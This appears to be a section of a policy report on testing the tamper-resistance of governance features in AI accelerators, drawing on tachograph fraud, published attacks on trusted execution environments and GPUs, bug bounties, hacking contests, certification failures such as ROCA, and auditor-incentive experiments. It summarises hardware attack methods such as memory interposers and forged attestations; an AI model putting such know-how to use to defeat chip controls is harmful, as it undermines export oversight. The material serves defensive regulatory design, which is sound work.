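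The best-known way to cheat a tachograph is to place a strong magnet beside its motion sensor. The magnet stops the sensor from detecting that the gears are turning, so the sensor reports over an encrypted link that the lorry is standing still. The sensor has its own certificate, but the attack interferes with the physical signal the sensor measures, without breaking the encryption.

The EU has changed the design several times in response to such problems. European Commission (2011) describes a two-year consultation on the tachograph's security that ended in March 2009 and led to new technical specifications the same year. Those specifications require the recording unit to compare the sensor's signal with a second source of movement data. Since 2019 new vehicles have had a smart tachograph with satellite positioning and a radio link that lets officers query a passing lorry (Galileo GNSS's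 *Important milestones towards the new European Smart Tachograph*). The second version can also check that the positioning signals come from Europe's Galileo satellites. A JRC paper (Baldini, Sportiello and colleagues, 2018) describes the redesign as a response to the older device's limitations.

One of those limitations was in the common specification. The digital certificates that tachographs use to recognise each other had no expiry date, which the EU rules reproduced by EU Monitor list as a known vulnerability. Products from every vendor that followed the specification were therefore equally weak in this respect.

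Cheating continued after the changes of 2009. In *TISPOL warns of evolving Technology for tachograph fraud*, AndrewT (2016) reports a warning from the European traffic police network that manipulation had become so sophisticated that only technical experts could uncover it. Dutch and Belgian officers were reporting more and more manipulation systems. The warning appeared on a compliance company's website, and such companies benefit from concern about fraud, but the police had no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard their job was.

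None of this shows whether one vendor's tachograph is harder to cheat than another's, and roadside results would be hard to use for that. If officers checked 10,000 lorries with each vendor's tachograph, they might find 50 manipulated in each group. But if they notice 80% of manipulations on vendor A's device and 20% on vendor B's, the true rates are about 0.6% and 2.5%, so the two products look equally secure even though B's is manipulated four times as often. Officers also tend to stop lorries they already suspect. Age complicates the comparison too, since the European Commission's *TRACE II Tachograph Enforcement Guidance* (2023) distinguishes three versions of the first digital generation alone, before the smart tachographs. A fair comparison would need random stops, devices of the same generation, and a test of how often officers spot planted manipulations.

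### What carries over to accelerators

A meter inside an accelerator has an advantage over a tachograph because it can count operations in the same silicon that performs them, without a gearbox sensor or cable. The owner might still tamper with the inputs the meter relies on. For example, a meter of powered hours needs a clock, and if the owner can slow that clock from outside, the meter will sign a total that is too low. The evaluators' attack list should therefore include the clock, the power supply and every other input, even where the protection profile puts them outside the target of evaluation.

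The tachograph's second source of movement data also has a counterpart in electricity use. Suppose a site has 10,000 accelerators that each draw 700 watts when busy and 100 when idle. Before cooling, the chips draw 7 megawatts when all are busy and 1 megawatt when all are idle. If the chips' meters show a month of idleness but the power company supplied 7 megawatts throughout, an inspector should visit. This check is crude, because a chip's power use depends on the job and an owner could blame other equipment in the building. But it works for every vendor's chips and doesn't rely on any device key.

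The German case shows that the law behind the certificates can leave phased requirements open to legal challenge. A regulator might want to accept weaker chips at first and raise the minimum later, as BSI tried to do with functions. If the statute requires the full standard from the first day, a company that dislikes the rule can ask a court to stop it. American courts would apply different law, but a clause expressly allowing a lower starting level would remove this ground for a challenge.

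Experience with resistance to attack carries over least to AI chips, because the rewards for a successful attack differ so much. A haulier who defeats a tachograph gains some extra driving hours from one lorry. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour, a year's use of one AI accelerator is worth about $17,500, and a year's use of 10,000 is worth about $175 million.

Inspectors can also reach lorries more easily than accelerators. Officers can stop lorries on public roads, and the same EU rules apply to a Polish lorry in Germany as in Poland. Approved workshops also examine every tachograph at least once every two years. Accelerators sit in private buildings, often in countries where American officials can enter only if the owner or the local government agrees. If inspectors get in, having many chips in one place helps them. By the 3/*n* rule, a random sample of 300 chips from one hall would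 very probably include an altered meter if 1% of the chips had one, though the inspectors would still have to recognise it.

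## Independent attacks, bug bounties and public contests

Outside researchers have attacked the servers that hold AI accelerators, and a few have attacked the accelerators themselves. Most of this work concerns confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts a customer's data in memory so that the company running the server cannot read it. Before sending any data, the customer asks for an attestation that the protected area, called a trusted execution environment, is genuine. The attacker in these studies controls the server and can often open its case, as an accelerator's owner could.

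### Attestation keys for under $1,000

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed the attack described in *TEE.fail*. They placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between a server's processor and its memory and observed the encrypted data passing through. The equipment cost under $1,000 second-hand, and a hobbyist could assemble it. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

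The team attacked Intel servers that Intel's own checks rated as up to date and fully trusted, and extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestations. Anyone with the key can use any computer to sign a false attestation. The team also extracted a signing key from a program inside the protected environment on one of AMD's newer server processors. This shows that the memory encryption failed, but it is a lesser result than extracting AMD's own attestation key.

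The researchers also ran GPU work with no protection while passing Nvidia's attestation. They did this without breaking a GPU, by presenting a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own. A location check that requires a signed reply from one registered accelerator would be less exposed to this, since the borrowed attestation would come from the wrong chip. A meter that sent its totals through the host server's protected environment would be more exposed, because a forged Intel attestation would make whatever the host reported appear genuine.

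Some organisations that rely on trusted execution environments have since started to check where the hardware is, and a stricter version of this check accepts only listed processors in secure data centres. An export regulator cannot use this defence, because it is trying to establish where the chips are.

TEE.fail extended WireTap, an earlier attack on older Intel servers. WireTap's equipment cost about $1,000, and the equipment for Battering RAM, an attack by another team, cost under $50 (The Hacker News, 2025). *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) attacked newer servers with a $159 device that takes minutes to install. Unlike earlier devices for this type of memory, it does not slow the memory down, so an operator is less likely to notice it. The attack in *Mior* (2026) needs no extra hardware.

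| Attack | Made public | Equipment | What the attackers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Under $50 | Read and changed protected memory on older Intel servers |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | About $1,000 | Took an attestation key from an older Intel server |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Took attestation keys from newer Intel servers and a program's key from an AMD server |
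| Mior | September 2026 | Software only | Forged attestations on AMD servers |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | Forged attestations on Intel servers and interfered with protected machines on AMD servers |

A regulator cannot use these results to rank the two vendors, because different teams chose different targets. *Mior* came from a team that had attacked the same part of AMD's processors before, so a count of published attacks would partly measure how long that team had worked on AMD.

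The $159 for DDRop covers the parts for one device in a batch of ten. It excludes assembly and the work of nine researchers, so it corresponds to a smuggler's cost per chip, *a*, rather than the fixed cost, *F*. If every server held eight accelerators and needed its own device, the parts would cost about $20 per accelerator. The researchers have published the complete design, so the next attacker can avoid much of the fixed cost.

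### Attacks on accelerators themselves

The closest published case to a defeated governance feature involves an old chip, the CMP 170HX, a version of Nvidia's A100 accelerator that Nvidia had restricted to make it suitable only for cryptocurrency mining. In *FACEB13D exploit*, Krohn (2026) reports unlocking the chip's full 200 teraflops and 64 GB of usable memory. The case is similar to an attack on a governance feature because the owner wanted to remove a limit the vendor had placed on the chip.

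This shows how an attacker's costs can change, though it isn't evidence that anyone could do the same to an H100 or a Blackwell chip, which have newer security designs. The card lost most of its original purpose when Ethereum mining ended, so experimenters had little to lose by ruining a few. Today's accelerators will also become cheap one day, and a flaw that someone finds in them then might still be exploitable in newer chips that share the design.

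Other attacks on Nvidia's GPUs are less relevant to smuggling. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* describes how University of Toronto researchers took over a computer by corrupting its graphics card's memory. In a separate test in *GPUBreach* (2026), they recovered another program's temporary private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. The researchers used workstation cards, which have a different type of memory from data-centre accelerators such as the H100. Smugglers already control the computer, so taking it over would help them only if it led to the device key or the firmware.

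The attack is still a useful warning about relying on a vendor's fix. For a year, Nvidia had recommended error-correcting memory against such attacks. Amir (2026), in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, reports that a later attack, GPUThor, casts doubt on that advice.

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues studied the H100 in its confidential mode. They identified six routes by which data passes between the host processor and the GPU, and confirmed leaks or tampering risks on three. On the first, for example, the contents of commands were encrypted but most of the information about them was readable. None of these findings exposed the chip's identity key. The researchers could not assess the sixth route because Nvidia keeps the relevant software closed.

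### Three vendors and their excluded attacks

A vendor decides which attacks its product should withstand and does not count attacks outside that scope as failures. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no defence against TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for its confidential computing.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) likewise keeps such physical attacks out of scope. For WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It advised customers to understand the physical protection of the machines they trust. That advice is useful to a bank choosing a cloud company, but not to a regulator when the attacker owns the machine. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it could not update the memory encryption on existing processors,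 so widening the scope would not have protected servers already sold.

In their August 2025 paper for Nvidia, Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks" in the scope and set the goal that interposers on memory and other connections should not leak data or code. They exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" but don't give a price or class of equipment that separates the two. Nvidia's confidential computing also needs a host processor from Intel or AMD, which both exclude interposer attacks from their scope, so the companies that make the parts of a combined system have assumed different attackers.

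Software attacks can be out of scope too. AMD's *TDXRay* lists the side-channel techniques from one study of Intel processors among behaviours that AMD already documents and excludes. But AMD assigned a CVE to the attack in *SKYFALL*, which lets privileged software read data from protected machines on AMD processors. A regulator who searched the CVE catalogue for AMD's confidential computing would therefore find SKYFALL but could miss the $1,000 interposer, although an owner who can open the machine could use either.

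The public record also lags behind what vendors know. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers told Intel and AMD about Battering RAM in February 2025, and both vendors published advisories the day the research came out that autumn. For about seven months, anyone who hadn't been told about the attack could have reported in good faith that no such attack existed.

If vendor A excludes every attack that involves opening the server and vendor B excludes none, B is likely to have more acknowledged flaws even if its chips are harder to attack. To compare them, a regulator would have to ask about every known attack that the attacker in its protection profile could carry out, whether or not the vendor counts it as a flaw.

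### The price of a flaw

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a security flaw. Intel raised its usual maximum to $100,000 in 2018, and AMD offered up to $30,000 when it opened its programme to the public in 2024. For years Nvidia offered public credit but no money. A larger bounty does not necessarily mean a more secure product, although a company confident in its product can afford to promise more.

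Bug bounties depend mainly on what a flaw would cost the company that pays them. heise online's *GPUBreach* reports that Google offered $600 for that attack, while some flaws in its Chrome browser earn $43,000. Google presumably judged that GPUBreach did little harm to its own services, so the difference doesn't show that Chrome is seventy times as hard to break.

A bounty that somebody has claimed is better evidence, because it shows that at least one person could find a flaw and was willing to give it up for that price. An unclaimed bounty is hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher has a probability *π* of finding a flaw, would earn a bounty *B* plus publicity worth *R*, and must spend *C* on time and equipment and destroy *k* chips that cost *p* each. Looking for the flaw pays only if

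*π*(*B* + *R*) > *C* + *kp*

Suppose a researcher has a 20% chance of breaking a chip, and success would bring publicity worth $50,000 on top of the bounty. The work costs $40,000, plus the price of three chips the researcher expects to ruin. If the chip is a microcontroller that costs a dollar, a bounty of about $150,000 makes the attempt worthwhile. If it is an accelerator that costs $30,000, the bounty has to exceed $600,000. A $200,000 bounty would therefore attract researchers to the microcontroller but not to the accelerator, even though the two are equally hard to attack.

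Publicity distorts the comparison in the other direction. Breaking an Nvidia chip makes headlines, so researchers may attack one for a small reward and ignore a less famous vendor's chip that is easier to break.

For a bounty to work, a researcher who finds a flaw must also prefer the bounty to other offers, and a smuggler with 10,000 chips could afford to pay millions of dollars for a working attack. Most researchers would refuse to sell to a smuggler, but the smuggler needs only one who agrees. Or the smuggler might already employ the researcher, in which case nobody outside would learn of the flaw.

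### Two contests with prizes

In 2020 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, invited the same pool of researchers to attack several experimental secure processors. More than 580 people spent over 13,000 hours on the contest, called FETT, between July and October. They found ten valid flaws, seven critical and three of high severity, or roughly one for every 1,300 hours. DARPA did not break down the total by design in its announcement. The University of Michigan reported that nobody had broken its processor, Morpheus.

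Morpheus's clean record is impressive, but a clean record can come from luck. Suppose four designs are equally strong, researchers divide their time equally among them, and the ten flaws they find are spread at random across the designs. The chance that a particular design has none is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%. In about 22% of such contests, at least one of the four would have none, and anyone who then declared an unbroken design the strongest would be wrong.

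FETT's designs also protected different applications. The researchers reached them through the cloud, so FETT is a good model for testing firmware, but it did not test the physical attacks an owner could make with a laser or an interposer.

Raspberry Pi, which makes small, cheap computers, ran a contest that allowed physical attacks. In August 2024 it offered $10,000 to anyone who could extract a secret from the protected memory of its new microcontroller, the RP2350. Nobody had won after a month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of December. Four entries succeeded, using methods that ranged from disturbing the power supply to applying a laser and a focused ion beam. The company had promised a single prize but paid all four entrants in full. A separate team that the company had hired found another attack.

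The contest gives a rough upper limit on what it cost to defeat the Raspberry Pi chip in 2024, since somebody was willing to do it for the chance of winning $20,000 and the publicity. It is less clear how much the larger prize mattered, because the entrants also had almost four more months. They also worked under unusually good conditions. The chip costs about a dollar, and Raspberry Pi had published much of its security code.

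In 2025 Raspberry Pi released a revised chip with fixes and began a second challenge, again with a $20,000 prize. This time entrants had to use side channels to recover a key from the code that decrypts the chip's firmware. A regulator could not compare the two rounds directly because they set different tasks. But a vendor that offered the same prize for the same task on each new version of a chip would produce a rough record of whether the chip was getting harder to attack.

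### Los Alamos and the seals

The best example of testing many vendors' products on one scale comes from tamper-indicating seals, a much simpler technology. These are the tags and locks that show whether anyone has opened a container. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years defeating them. An attacker defeats a seal by opening it and then leaving it, or a convincing replacement, in place so that the usual inspection finds nothing wrong. A governance feature fails in much the same way when a chip passes a check it should fail.

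The team recorded how long one practised person with low-tech tools needed to defeat each seal, and how much the attack cost. Across 244 kinds of seal, the median time was 12 minutes to devise an attack and 43 seconds to carry it out. The median cost was $5 for tools and 9 cents per attack for materials. More expensive seals were hardly more secure than cheap ones.

Johnston's measurements separate the effort of devising an attack from the effort of repeating it. Evaluators blur this distinction when they add up attack-potential points. If a seal had the median value on every measure, defeating 10,000 such seals would take a smuggler about 120 hours and cost around $900, nearly all of it for repetition.

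One drawback of this method is that a team learns from each product, so the last seal it tests may look weaker than the first. A time of 43 seconds also applies only to people as skilled as Johnston's team, and a product that withstands their tools might fail against better ones. With accelerators, many attempts would fail outright. If a team spends 400 hours on a chip without success, the regulator should record the time as "more than 400 hours" instead of leaving the attempt out of the average.

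### Designing a fair contest

A regulator could combine these approaches by inviting the same teams to attack the same function on every vendor's accelerator. The goals would have to be the same for every vendor, with the same prize for each goal. One goal might be to make a chip sign a location reply while it runs altered firmware, and another to make its meter undercount by 10%. Half the teams should start with vendor A and half with vendor B, so that practice on the first chip does not always help attacks on the same vendor's chip.

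The teams would need free samples. Giving five teams ten chips from each of two vendors, at $30,000 a chip, would cost $3 million, a quarter of the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the whole Chip Security Act through 2031. Vendors might reduce the cost by supplying chips that have an intact security block but are unfit for sale because some of their arithmetic units do not work.

It is harder to give teams equal documentation for each vendor's chip. Gu and colleagues had to piece together how the H100's security works from patents, a forum post, open-source drivers and their own measurements, because Nvidia leaves many details unpublished. If vendor A publishes its boot code and vendor B does not, a contest partly measures B's secrecy. Secrecy slows attackers down, but one leak can end that advantage for every chip. The regulator could set a list of documents that each vendor must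 give to every team. Letting teams work for a few weeks before they receive the documents would show how much of a chip's resistance depends on secrecy.

Even with equal conditions, the teams may be better at attacking one kind of chip. The regulator can check for this by asking each vendor to plant flaws of similar difficulty in a special version of the firmware. Suppose products A and B each contain 12 planted flaws, and the teams find nine in A and three in B. They also find three real flaws in A and one in B. The teams seem to catch 75% of the flaws in A and 25% of those in B, which suggests that each product has about four real flaws, even though the raw count makes A look worse.

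Such an estimate is very uncertain. Finding three of 12 planted flaws is compatible with a detection rate from about 5% to 57%, so B might have between two and 18 real flaws, and the role of luck in finding the one real flaw widens that range further. Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than natural ones, and a vendor would have an incentive to make its own too obvious, because a high detection rate makes its product look thoroughly searched. Someone other than the vendor should therefore design them. Most would have to be in firmware, since planting one in silicon would require manufacturing a special chip.

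The prize could also rise over time, perhaps starting at $50,000 for each vendor and doubling every three months until someone claims it. If a team claims A's prize at $100,000 and nobody claims B's until it reaches $800,000, that is fairly good evidence that B is harder to attack. Stuart Schechter proposed measuring software security in a similar way in 2002. A researcher who finds a flaw early could wait for a bigger prize, but would risk losing it to someone else. The comparison works only if several capable teams are competing and none has a better offer from a smuggler.

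Before the contest starts, the regulator would have to decide what happens if a team finds a flaw that no update can fix. Researchers usually publish after giving the vendor time to respond, and outsiders can then check the result. But publication would also let every owner of that model learn how to evade the rules, and thousands of the chips might already be abroad. The regulator could delay publication of the technical details but immediately tell inspectors which model is affected, so they can visit those chips more often. It would have to put this in the contest rules, since a team that expected to publish might otherwise refuse to take part.

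## The record of certified products and paid laboratories

A contest tests a few products for a few months. Certification bodies have issued thousands of certificates over more than 25 years, so a regulator can also examine which certified products later turned out to have flaws and why the laboratories missed them.

### Whether higher levels go with fewer flaws

The sec-certs project at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic collects the public documents behind Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certificates. It also links certified products to the National Vulnerability Database, where NIST lists the products each CVE affects. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to study flaws in products with 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates.

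The researchers' program compares a certificate's title, vendor and version number with the product names in the database. If the names are similar enough, it counts the flaws recorded for that product as flaws in the certified one. The researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found 89% of the matches correct.

The program linked 362 certificates, or 7%, to at least one flaw. But it could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database, and 53% of those had a flaw. Neither percentage is a real failure rate. The 7% includes products missing from the database as if they had no flaws, and the 53% is probably too high because the database often lists a product only after somebody has reported a flaw in it.

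The researchers then used rank correlations to compare the flaws with the certificates' assurance requirements. A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher level always goes with fewer or milder flaws, and 0 would mean no relation.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
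| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Flaw handling | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Products with a higher AVA_VAN level had only slightly fewer known flaws, but the flaws were noticeably less severe. Judging by the squared correlation, the level accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the severity rankings. Flaw handling, the requirement behind the plus sign on Nvidia's EAL4+ certificate for DRIVE OS, was not associated with fewer or less severe flaws.

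These correlations don't show that stricter evaluation made the products safer. Vendors that already write careful code may be more willing to apply for a high level, and products at high levels may be simpler or attract less attention from researchers. The program also counts flaws in parts of a product that the laboratory never examined, and average severity can be calculated only for products with at least one known flaw.

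The study also left out smartcards, because their makers rarely report flaws through the database. According to *Chain of trust* (2024), smartcards account for 72% of active certificates at EAL4 or above. The correlations are therefore least informative about small, highly protected chips, the closest match to an accelerator's security block.

About 41% of the linked flaws were public before the product got its certificate. The vendor may have patched them by then, but the certification documents don't show whether it did. One vendor took three years after certification to fix three flaws that had been public beforehand.

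### ROCA and the step nobody checked

The study found only two distinct flaws in certified smartcards, but one of them was among the worst in any certified product. In October 2017, *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) disclosed that a software library on Infineon's security chips had been producing weak keys for at least five years. The chips were in identity cards, login tokens and laptops, and the researchers confirmed about 760,000 weak keys.

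The keys were for RSA, a widely used method for signatures and encryption. To make an RSA key, a chip picks two large secret prime numbers and publishes their product. The key is safe as long as nobody can work out the primes from the product. Finding large primes takes a chip some time, and Infineon's library looked only among numbers of the form

*p* = *kM* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*)

where *M* is a fixed product of many small primes, and only *k* and *a* vary. Few primes have this form, so an attacker has far less to search. Anyone who had the public key could work out the private one without touching the chip. For a common key length of 2,048 bits, this took up to 140 years of work for one processor core, which an attacker could divide among thousands of rented cores for $20,000 to $40,000.

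Devices with the flaw had FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria certificates, some of the Common Criteria ones at EAL5+. Infineon had included the library in the evaluation, and a certificate from BSI (2017) for one of its chips lists the flawed version by number as part of the product. Matyáš (2023) explains in *From ROCA (Fun & troubles with RSA keypairs) to improved security certification* that evaluators examined the random number generator and whether the chip protected a finished key against side channels and induced faults, but not how the library turned random numbers into primes.

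In the evaluators' defence, nobody had published a weakness in primes of this form. But the flaw could be detected without opening a chip or reading its code. Matyáš's group had looked for patterns in more than 60 million key pairs collected from 22 software libraries and 16 types of smartcard. A regulator could run similar checks on the public keys a vendor lists for its accelerators, although many flaws would leave no pattern in the keys. Certification schemes have since paid more attention to how chips generate keys.

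An accelerator with the ROCA flaw would be cheap to defeat. Matyáš estimates that someone who already owns the computers would spend about $1,000 on electricity to break one 2,048-bit key. In the earlier comparison of two vendors, the large buyer switched only when the attack cost more than $4,060 per chip. Using elliptic-curve keys would avoid this flaw, but in 2024 an attack called EUCLEAK extracted such keys from certified Infineon chips.

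ROCA also affected many certificates. Janovsky and colleagues' program links 16 certificates directly to the flaw and finds 119 more that refer to those 16. Estonia's government learned that its identity cards were affected only at about the start of September 2017, seven months after the researchers had told Infineon. A warning sent to EU countries in June had named two products from another company. Following the references from those products would have led to over a hundred related certificates, but not to Estonia's, because its cards used a different Infineon chip with the same library. Estonia revoked the digital certificates of 760,000 cards in November 2017.

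Two accelerator vendors might likewise license the same security block or library. A regulator would need a list of each certified chip's components and their version numbers to find out quickly whether a flaw in one vendor's product also affected another's.

### Payment terminals and a paperclip

In ROCA, the evaluators overlooked a step. The failure of two payment terminals in Britain is harder to excuse, because the written requirements covered the attack. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, two of the most widely used terminals in Britain, where customers inserted their bank card and typed their PIN.

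Visa had approved both terminals. Its rules required either that defeating the tamper detection cost more than $25,000 per terminal, or that planting a device to steal PINs be detectable, take more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000. The Ingenico terminal had also passed an evaluation for APACS, the British banks' payments association, against a protection profile that required it to resist such devices.

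Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson bought the terminals for under $20 each. After some practice, they could defeat one with a bent paperclip and the other with a needle in minutes, and obtain everything needed to make a working copy of a customer's card. Their *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* puts the cost of the recording equipment at a couple of hundred pounds. They repeated the attack for the BBC on a terminal in a London shop, with the owner's consent.

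Most of the individual protections worked. Both terminals guarded the banks' secret keys fairly well, and the Ingenico had a mesh of sensors to detect drilling. But the card and the terminal exchanged the PIN unencrypted, over a line that these protections did not cover. British banks had saved about $1 per card on some 70 million accounts by issuing cards that could not encrypt the PIN. An insider told the researchers that engineers on a similar product had met or exceeded best practice for each module, but nobody had explained how the modules fitted together. An accelerator could have the same weakness if its designers protected the device key but not the connection that carries the meter's count to the signing circuit.

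Drimer and colleagues suspect that no cheap, compact terminal could have met the requirements. If so, an honest laboratory would have had to fail every product, which would be difficult for a company that depends on vendors for income. This is another reason to phase in AVA_VAN.5 for accelerators.

APACS replied that the evaluations had not been defective, that tampering was harder than the researchers described, and that criminals had simpler methods. It did not withdraw its approval, and it would not name the laboratory or release the report. Visa did not respond.

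GCHQ, the intelligence agency that ran the British Common Criteria scheme, said instead that the Ingenico terminal was "Common Criteria evaluated" but not "Common Criteria certified". A licensed laboratory had tested it, but no certification body had reviewed the work. GCHQ did not object to the word "evaluated", even though few shopkeepers or courts would have known the difference. An export rule for chips would therefore have to require a certificate from a named certification body, not just an evaluation.

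### How vendors can game an evaluation

One way a vendor can make certification easier is to narrow the target of evaluation, the part of the product that is assessed. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes the IBM 4758, a module that banks used to protect their keys. It was certified at FIPS 140 level 4, the highest level, but the evaluation excluded the banking software that controlled who could extract which keys. In 2001 Bond found that one person could use this software to obtain the most sensitive keys after about two days of computing, without attacking the tamper protection.

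Janovsky and colleagues mention a network camera whose evaluation treated the network as trusted. The report stated that attackers had "no chance to connect any malicious devices" to the network. A buyer who needed the camera to resist attacks over the network would have learned nothing useful from the certificate.

A product built from certified parts can also be insecure without any gaming. The certified smartcard Athena IDProtect used a certified cryptographic library that offered both secure functions and fast ones, and the fast ones had no protection against some side channels. The card's developers probably used the fast functions by mistake, and the card leaked its key. To limit such risks, the German and Dutch certification bodies require a fresh evaluation of the oldest certificate in a combination every 18 months.

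The vendor can also choose its laboratory. Murdoch and colleagues expect vendors to prefer one that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner, and report that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business. This conflict of interest is fairly new, since the National Security Agency evaluated products itself under the American scheme that preceded the Common Criteria.

The main safeguard is the certification body's review, backed by the threat of withdrawing a laboratory's licence. GCHQ argued that this direct involvement counters any "race to the bottom". Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence, which could mean the laboratories are good or governments are reluctant to punish them. The payment terminals are poor evidence against GCHQ's argument, since no certification body was involved. Certification bodies did miss ROCA, but under two different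 schemes, which suggests a shared blind spot more than a lenient laboratory.

A vendor can also influence the test because it usually supplies the laboratory's samples. It could pick chips from its best production batch or load firmware with stricter settings than customers receive. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. A vendor that knew which jobs the testers would run could similarly program an accelerator's meter to behave differently during the test. To guard against these tactics, the regulator could buy chips from ordinary resellers, compare their firmware with that of the laboratory's samples, and change the test jobs each time.

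A checklist known in advance helps attackers as well as vendors. Eurosmart's *Added-value of high level security evaluation methodology versus Push-button testing* notes that some vendors like automated test suites because they can run them privately before the laboratory does. A vendor that fixes every fault on a published list does improve its product, but attackers can find out which tests the product has passed and spend all their time on attacks those tests don't cover. Eurosmart represents smartcard makers and some of the laboratories that evaluate them, so it has an interest in defending expert evaluation, but the argument holds regardless.

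Drimer and colleagues proposed that certification bodies pay $10,000 for each flaw that outsiders find in a product certified at EAL3, and $100,000 at EAL4. Certification bodies would then lose money when the laboratories they supervise are careless. These sums look too small for accelerators, given that the researcher in the earlier example needed more than $600,000.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

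The best evidence on whether paying evaluators differently changes their reports comes from factory audits. The Indian state of Gujarat requires plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, run with the state regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a reformed system and left the other 240 in the ordinary one.

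| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant pays about 24,000 rupees ($480) | A central fund pays 45,000 rupees ($900) on average |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | A 20% chance that engineers repeat a measurement unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors, in the second year only |

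Auditors ordinarily charged less than the roughly 40,000 rupees it cost to take and analyse samples at a typical textile plant, so some were probably inventing readings. Gujarat could already remove dishonest auditors from its list, much as governments can withdraw a laboratory's licence, but this threat had not prevented dishonest reporting.

Under the ordinary system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The reform cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors in the reformed system also reported pollution 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher, relative to the repeat measurements. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement did not come merely from using better firms.

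Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those plants, so they had the most to lose from an honest report. A chip vendor would have less reason to make its chips more secure if a bad evaluation did not stop it from exporting them.

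The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much each reform contributed. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the reforms depend on each other. Without random assignment, for example, an auditor could still profit from a reputation for leniency. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

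The reforms should also work well for conformance tests. If one laboratory reports that a chip rejects altered firmware, another can repeat the test in an afternoon, and a different result would be suspicious.

Expert evaluation is harder to check, because two honest laboratories can disagree. If each has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw, only one of them will find it 48% of the time, so a bonus for agreement would partly reward luck. There are also far fewer evaluations. If there are five a year and each has a 20% chance of being repeated, the regulator will see about one repeat a year and might need a decade to recognise a lenient laboratory. It could learn faster by having a second laboratory spend a few weeks on every chip, or by planting known flaws in the samples.

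The regulator could easily copy central payment, but assigning laboratories at random would meet more resistance. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, whereas few laboratories can attack a chip at the AVA_VAN.5 level, and a vendor has to trust the laboratory with its design. The regulator could let each vendor veto one laboratory for a stated reason, then choose at random from the rest.

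A certification scheme would also have to decide which laboratories could take part. In May 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment for the American market, voted to stop recognising test laboratories owned or controlled by foreign adversaries, including China. A similar rule for AI chips would help protect chip designs and keep a hostile government from influencing the results, but it would not address the conflict of interest at an American laboratory that gets most of its income from one chip vendor.

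### The bill for five vendors

Laboratories usually negotiate their prices privately, so public figures are rough. In 2023 Matyáš estimated that a Common Criteria certificate costs more than $100,000 and takes more than three months. Janovsky and colleagues estimated that certification under a group of schemes that includes FIPS 140 costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and takes months or even years. They note that higher levels cost more but don't give separate prices.

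Recent certificates give a better idea of the time:

| Product and level | What the dates show | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, FIPS 140-3 level 2 | Under test at some point in 2025, certified in July 2026 | More than 6 months |
| Nvidia DRIVE OS, EAL4+ with AVA_VAN.3 | First security target in August 2024, certified in February 2026 | About 18 months |
| First German smart meter gateway, AVA_VAN.5 | Profile in spring 2014, certified in December 2018 | Over 4½ years, including product design |

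To estimate the yearly cost, suppose five vendors each release one new accelerator a year. Suppose also that a FIPS validation costs $200,000 and an expert evaluation at AVA_VAN.5 costs $1 million, though the $1 million figure is a guess.

| Item | Cost per chip model | Five vendors, per year |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 validation | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Expert evaluation at AVA_VAN.5 | $1 million | $5 million |
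| Repeat of one expert evaluation | – | $1 million |
| Total | | **$7 million** |

If an expert evaluation cost $2 million instead, the total would be $13 million. Neither figure includes the cost of the vendors' own engineers, who would have to write the documents and fix whatever the laboratory found.

A large vendor could easily afford its annual share of $1.4 million, which comes to $14 per chip if it sells 100,000 chips a year. A newcomer that sells 2,000 would pay $700 per chip. A central fund financed by a small levy on every chip would remove the newcomer's disadvantage and, as in Gujarat, stop vendors from paying their evaluators directly. If taxpayers paid instead, two years of evaluations would cost more than the $12 million that the Congressional Budget Office expects the whole Chip Security Act to cost through 2031.

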